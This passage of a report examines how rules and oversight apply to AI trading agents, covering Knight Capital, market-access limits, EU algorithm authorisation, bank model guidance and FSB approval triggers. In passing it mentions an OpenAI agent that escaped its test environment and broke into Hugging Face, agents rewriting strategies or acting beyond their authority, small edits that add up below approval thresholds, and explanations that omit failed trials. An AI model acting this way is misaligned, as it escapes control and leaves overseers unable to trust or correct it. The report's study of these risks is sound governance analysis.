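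The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. The final positions were more than 3,000 times that limit. They grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so an enforced limit would have stopped the orders in about one second. Even a $100 million limit for the whole firm would have been reached in 41 seconds, and if the loss had shrunk in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $7 million.

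A person would have needed most of those 41 seconds to read the screen. That is the argument for enforcing the limit in software between the trading system and the exchange, so that it works whatever caused the error.

Knight had an earlier chance to learn this in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks used test data to quote prices in a live market. It fixed that fault but did not consider whether its controls would stop faulty orders from other systems. An operator who deletes one bad record from an agent's knowledge base and changes nothing else would be making a similar mistake. Old instructions can also survive in an agent, as Power Peg did in Knight's router. One trading agent kept citing a strategy after its user had deleted it.

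### Binding rules on orders and algorithms

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The rule is still in the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

The rule applies to brokers with direct access to a securities exchange or a similar trading system. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker must also restrict access to authorised people and send trade reports to its surveillance staff immediately. It must keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

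An agent's orders fall under these limits just as a person's do. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a fund's agent can't loosen them by rewriting its own code. But the rule doesn't require anyone to test the strategy or approve changes to it, so the agent could rewrite its strategy every night as long as its orders stayed within the limits. The limits mainly protect the broker and the market. A fund could lose $10 million through bad trades without coming near its broker's credit threshold.

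The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates US brokers, also requires registration of employees who design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies, according to a notice listed in FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. When an agent significantly modifies a strategy, it is less clear which employee should register, though the person who directs the agent seems the natural choice.

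The European Union regulates in more detail how firms develop and change algorithms. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm away from live trading before deploying or substantially updating it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or update. The firm must also set limits in advance on instruments, orders, positions and trading venues, and validate its systems every year.

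Once the algorithm is live, the firm's software must block orders outside set prices, values and volumes. After a set number of repeated executions, it must also disable the strategy until an employee turns it back on, a control aimed at errors like Knight's. Alerts must appear within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. The firm must also record each material change to the software, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

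A firm whose agent substantially rewrote a live strategy without that authorisation would therefore break the rule. The regulation gives no numerical test of what is substantial, so firms have to judge how many small edits add up to a substantial one. The authorisation requirement covers only algorithms that lead to order execution, so it doesn't apply if an agent recommends trades and people place the orders by hand.

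The EU's AI Act lists two high-risk uses in finance: judging individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. Trading and portfolio management aren't on the list, so an agent that only trades doesn't face the duties for high-risk systems.

### The bank guidance that leaves agents out

Model risk is the possibility of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The main US guidance on it for 15 years was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that much of the literature on AI in finance still cites. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. They also withdrew several related documents, including 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, as listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

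Under the new guidance, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. To do this, the bank checks the model's design and assumptions, compares its outputs with actual outcomes, and continues to monitor it as markets and data change. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, it should limit that use or monitor the model more closely. Banks should also keep an inventory of their models and apply the same principles to models they buy.

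The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve states that it isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must work out their own controls for such systems. A statistical signal may still meet the guidance's definition of a model even when the agent that wrote it is excluded. A bank could then validate each signal but have no guidance on the search that produced it, where most of the errors described in earlier sections arise. This gap may not be permanent, because the regulators plan to request information about AI models, including agents, according to KPMG (2026).

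### What regulators have said about agents

FINRA's 2026 annual report is the first to include a section on AI agents. Its concerns include agents that act without human approval or beyond their authority, and chains of reasoning that are hard to audit. For generative AI in general, the report describes logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Without a version record, a firm couldn't tell whether a change in an agent's trading came from the market or from a software update.

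Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, lists badly designed rewards as another risk, because an agent might optimise for something that harms investors or markets. His *Emerging Trend in GenAI* identifies trade execution agents as one of six types of agent that brokers are exploring, but adds no new legal requirements. In October 2026 FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, repeated that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI" and said identifiable people must be accountable for automated processes, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

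The SEC is also applying existing duties to AI. Its examiners will check whether firms' use of AI matches what they tell investors, and whether algorithms give advice that fits a client's profile or stated strategy, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). An agent that rewrites itself could make a fund's description of its strategy inaccurate within weeks. For example, a fund might describe itself as a long-term investor in large companies while its agent switches to short-term trades in small companies because they scored better.

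The most detailed international text is the FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which offers 12 practices as a menu rather than an international standard. They cover board responsibilities, data, testing, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers. Ho Hern Shin of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the work (FSB, 2026). The Singapore authority had proposed its own guidelines on AI risk, which covered AI agents, in November 2025.

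The final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. The FSB recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and that they supervise higher-risk uses more intensively. The intensity of supervision should also depend on how autonomous, complex and explainable a system is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* links regulators' concern partly to the July incident in which an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

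Financial firms have mostly argued for keeping such texts general. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) told the FSB that its practices and case studies shouldn't become prescriptive requirements. The GFMA response also cites a toolkit for supervisors that IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published in May. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it would rely on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

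| Text | Status | Treatment of an agent that rewrites its own strategy |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binding on US brokers with market access | Limits its orders, but not the rewriting |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Binding on EU firms that trade by algorithm | A designated person must authorise substantial updates |
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Guidance | Excludes agents |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance on existing rules | Describes the risks without adding requirements |
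| FSB's 12 practices | Guidance, final since October 2026 | Firms should define when an agent needs approval |
| US request for information on AI models | Announced as a plan in April 2026 | May lead to guidance |

None of the six requires a firm to count the trials behind a strategy or correct the strategy's result for luck. A supervisor could ask for both under the general duties to test and validate, but a firm could comply with every binding rule in the table and still trade a signal that an agent found by chance.

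### An investment policy as the boundary

Ang and colleagues designed a system in which agents do nearly all of the analysis and people remain in charge of the policy. Its 44 agents forecast the returns of 18 types of asset, build portfolios by 21 methods, review and vote on one another's proposals, and recommend a final mix. The paper illustrates the design with one worked example but does not test its performance. All three authors co-founded Altbridge, a New York company, and two of them run it.

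The agents' limits are set out in an investment policy statement, which institutional investors already write for human managers. It has hard limits, which the agents may not break, and soft targets, which they may miss if they explain why. In one example, the hard limits are a list of permitted assets and a maximum tracking error of 6%, which measures how far returns stray from those of a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The soft targets include volatility between 8% and 12% and a maximum fall in value of 25%.

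The agents' March 2026 portfolio had an expected volatility of 7.5%, below the target range. In a 30-year simulation, its largest fall was 25.6%, slightly more than the target. The targets are soft, so the agents report both deviations in a memo and the investment committee decides whether to accept them. Ang and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that committees already treat their policies this way. But soft targets constrain an agent only if the committee sometimes rejects its reasons for missing them, and a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any deviation.

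Another agent compares past forecasts with returns over the previous three years, looks for systematic errors, and edits the other agents' code and instructions. A person must approve changes above a certain size, while the system makes smaller ones without approval and logs them. The agent can't edit the policy statement or the instructions for complying with it.

That exclusion is the strongest part of the design. The size threshold is weaker, because small changes can add up. If a person has to approve only edits that move an asset's share of the portfolio by more than one percentage point, ten edits of 0.8 points in the same direction would move it by eight points without approval. Measuring each edit against the last version a person approved would prevent this.

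Three years of data is also very little for judging long-term forecasts. If shares do badly for three years, the agent may lower its forecasts just before they recover. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that it will take a long time to learn whether the edits improve results.

### What a reviewer can learn from an explanation

An agent's explanation is useful when a reviewer can compare it with something else. In the March run, the agent for fast-growing US companies forecast an annual return of 6.2%, two percentage points below an automatic weighted average of its methods. It explained that these shares were expensive and that it had given valuation-based methods a weight of 60% and the historical average only 5%.

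A reviewer can check this explanation against the paper's five estimates for these shares. The two valuation methods gave 3.5% and 3.2%, the historical one 13.3%, and the remaining two 10.0% and 9.7%. However those weights are split within each group, they imply a forecast between 6.0% and 6.3%, so the explanation matches the number. The reviewer can also look up the valuations and confirm that the shares were expensive.

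It is much harder to tell whether high valuations were the real reason. The agents cut their forecasts most for the most expensive shares and not at all for small US companies, which fits that explanation. Ang and colleagues point out that a general bias towards pessimism could produce a similar pattern. Separating the two explanations would require running the agents on periods when shares were cheap, but the language model's training data already covers what happened next.

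A reviewer can partly test why an agent made a decision by changing its inputs. If the agent receives the same report with lower valuations and still cuts its forecast by two points, valuation wasn't the reason. Running the unchanged report several times shows whether the agent's answer is consistent. Neither test requires the agent to describe its reasoning correctly.

An explanation also leaves things out. Explanations from the agents that favoured whichever three contracts their prompt listed would probably not have mentioned the list. An agent's account of a new signal may describe a sensible economic idea without mentioning the 400 other ideas that failed, so the reviewer also needs the trial ledger. Even an accurate explanation does not show that a strategy will make money.

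### The dispute over human approval

Some firms require a person to approve every trade. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, has a system that makes portfolio managers sign off on each suggested trade, according to *Keeping Humans in the Loop* by Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas. Sury argues that the firms using language models well treat them as fast junior researchers and don't let them make the final decision.

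Requiring a person to approve trades delays them, and the harm from that delay depends on the strategy. In Wang's 2026 data, no measurable gain remained an hour after a news headline, so a strategy that trades on news couldn't wait that long for approval. A strategy that changes its holdings once a month would lose almost nothing. The reviewer's workload also depends on the number of trades. If an agent makes 300 trades a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the review takes ten hours.

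Under pressure, approval can become a formality. Ang and colleagues warn that a committee that approves every memo without scrutiny will lose track of what the system is doing, as operators of automated aircraft and factories sometimes have. They suggest requiring the committee to record a response to each deviation.

Knight is an example from before language models. In March 2012, its chief executive signed the annual certification that the market access rule requires. The certification should have stated that the firm's controls complied with the rule, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and the chief executive didn't notice. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. All nine believed that the firm complied, but this proved wrong five months later.

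Supporters of human approval can argue that a signature still makes someone responsible for a strategy. An employee who could lose their job or licence over it has a reason to ask questions, and an agent faces neither risk. The argument is good when the employee has the time, information and authority to refuse, but otherwise the signature mainly determines whom to blame.

The FSB's triggers are a compromise in which people review only the riskier decisions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 trades a week, of which ten are faulty. A reviewer who glances at all 1,000 might catch two of the faulty trades. If a trigger selects 50 trades, including seven of the faulty ones, careful review might catch five. The three faulty trades that the trigger missed would never reach a person, so automatic limits have to cover every order.

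Other AI systems could also monitor trading agents. The Asian Banker interpreted the June draft as pointing banks towards this approach because human oversight was reaching its limits. A monitoring agent can read every trade without tiring, but it may miss the same problems as the trading agent. Simple software is more dependable for checking anything a firm can express as a number, such as the size of a position.

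When an agent writes its strategy as code, it seems best for people to spend their time approving the strategy rather than each trade. A reviewer can spend two days on one formula that will then be used for thousands of trades, and software can enforce the limits on each trade. This doesn't work as well for agents that make a fresh decision every time, because there is no fixed strategy to approve.

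### When many firms use similar models

A firm that controls its own agents can still be harmed by other firms' agents. If many funds build agents on the same few language models and give them the same news, the agents may buy the same shares and later try to sell them at the same time. The Asian Banker reports that the FSB's draft warned of this effect, which could deepen a downturn. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar concern in April 2025.

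The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the funds' orders. Suppose each of N funds has net daily orders that typically vary by s dollars around zero, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. Their combined orders will then typically vary by

s × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between funds | Typical net orders of 50 funds, at $10 million each |
|---|---|
| 0 | $71 million |
| 0.1 | $172 million |
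| 0.3 | $280 million |
| 0.8 | $448 million |

Even a modest correlation between agents makes a large difference. Most of the increase occurs at low correlations, so making agents slightly less alike would help little if their correlation stayed well above zero.

There is direct evidence that similar agents trade alike. It includes the 1,544 accounts that bought one cryptocurrency within an hour and the 50 Claude Opus agents that all bought shares in TSMC. Sury also cites finance professor Alejandro Lopez-Lira's finding that trading agents built on similar models responded to market signals in correlated ways. The same problem can arise inside one firm. Ang and colleagues consider it the risk most likely to worry an investment chief, because 21 portfolio methods that rely on one language model could amount to a single hidden bet.

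These examples probably overstate the danger to large markets. The agents in both fleets had nearly the same instructions and the same information, but competing firms have reasons to use different data, limits and holding periods. Many firms also use agents to write signals, which people then select and combine. Ang and colleagues note that their agents call fixed mathematical methods that give different portfolios, so shared errors come mainly from the language model's judgments. Firms can further reduce shared errors by using several models.

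Human investors also crowd into the same trades. In the summer of 2025, long-short equity funds, which bet on some shares and against others, lost an estimated 4% in less than two months while the market rose 8%. Sury cites this episode to show the effects of crowding but does not attribute it to language models. The effect of agents should therefore be measured as an addition to existing crowding. If 50 funds already had a correlation of 0.2 and agents raised it to 0.4, their typical combined orders would grow by about 38%, from $232 million to $321 million.

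It isn't always harmful for agents to trade alike. If they all recognise that a share is underpriced, their purchases bring its price closer to the right level sooner. The danger is greatest when many funds have bought the same shares with borrowed money and have to sell at the same time.

Loss limits can then make matters worse. Suppose 50 funds hold similar portfolios, and each must sell everything after a 10% loss. When the first fund reaches its limit, its sales push prices down and bring the next fund closer to its own. Each limit is reasonable for the fund that set it, but no fund can see how many others chose the same one. Selling gradually as losses grow, instead of all at once at a single threshold, would soften the effect. A fault like Knight's still calls for an immediate halt to new orders, but the firm can do that without selling anything.
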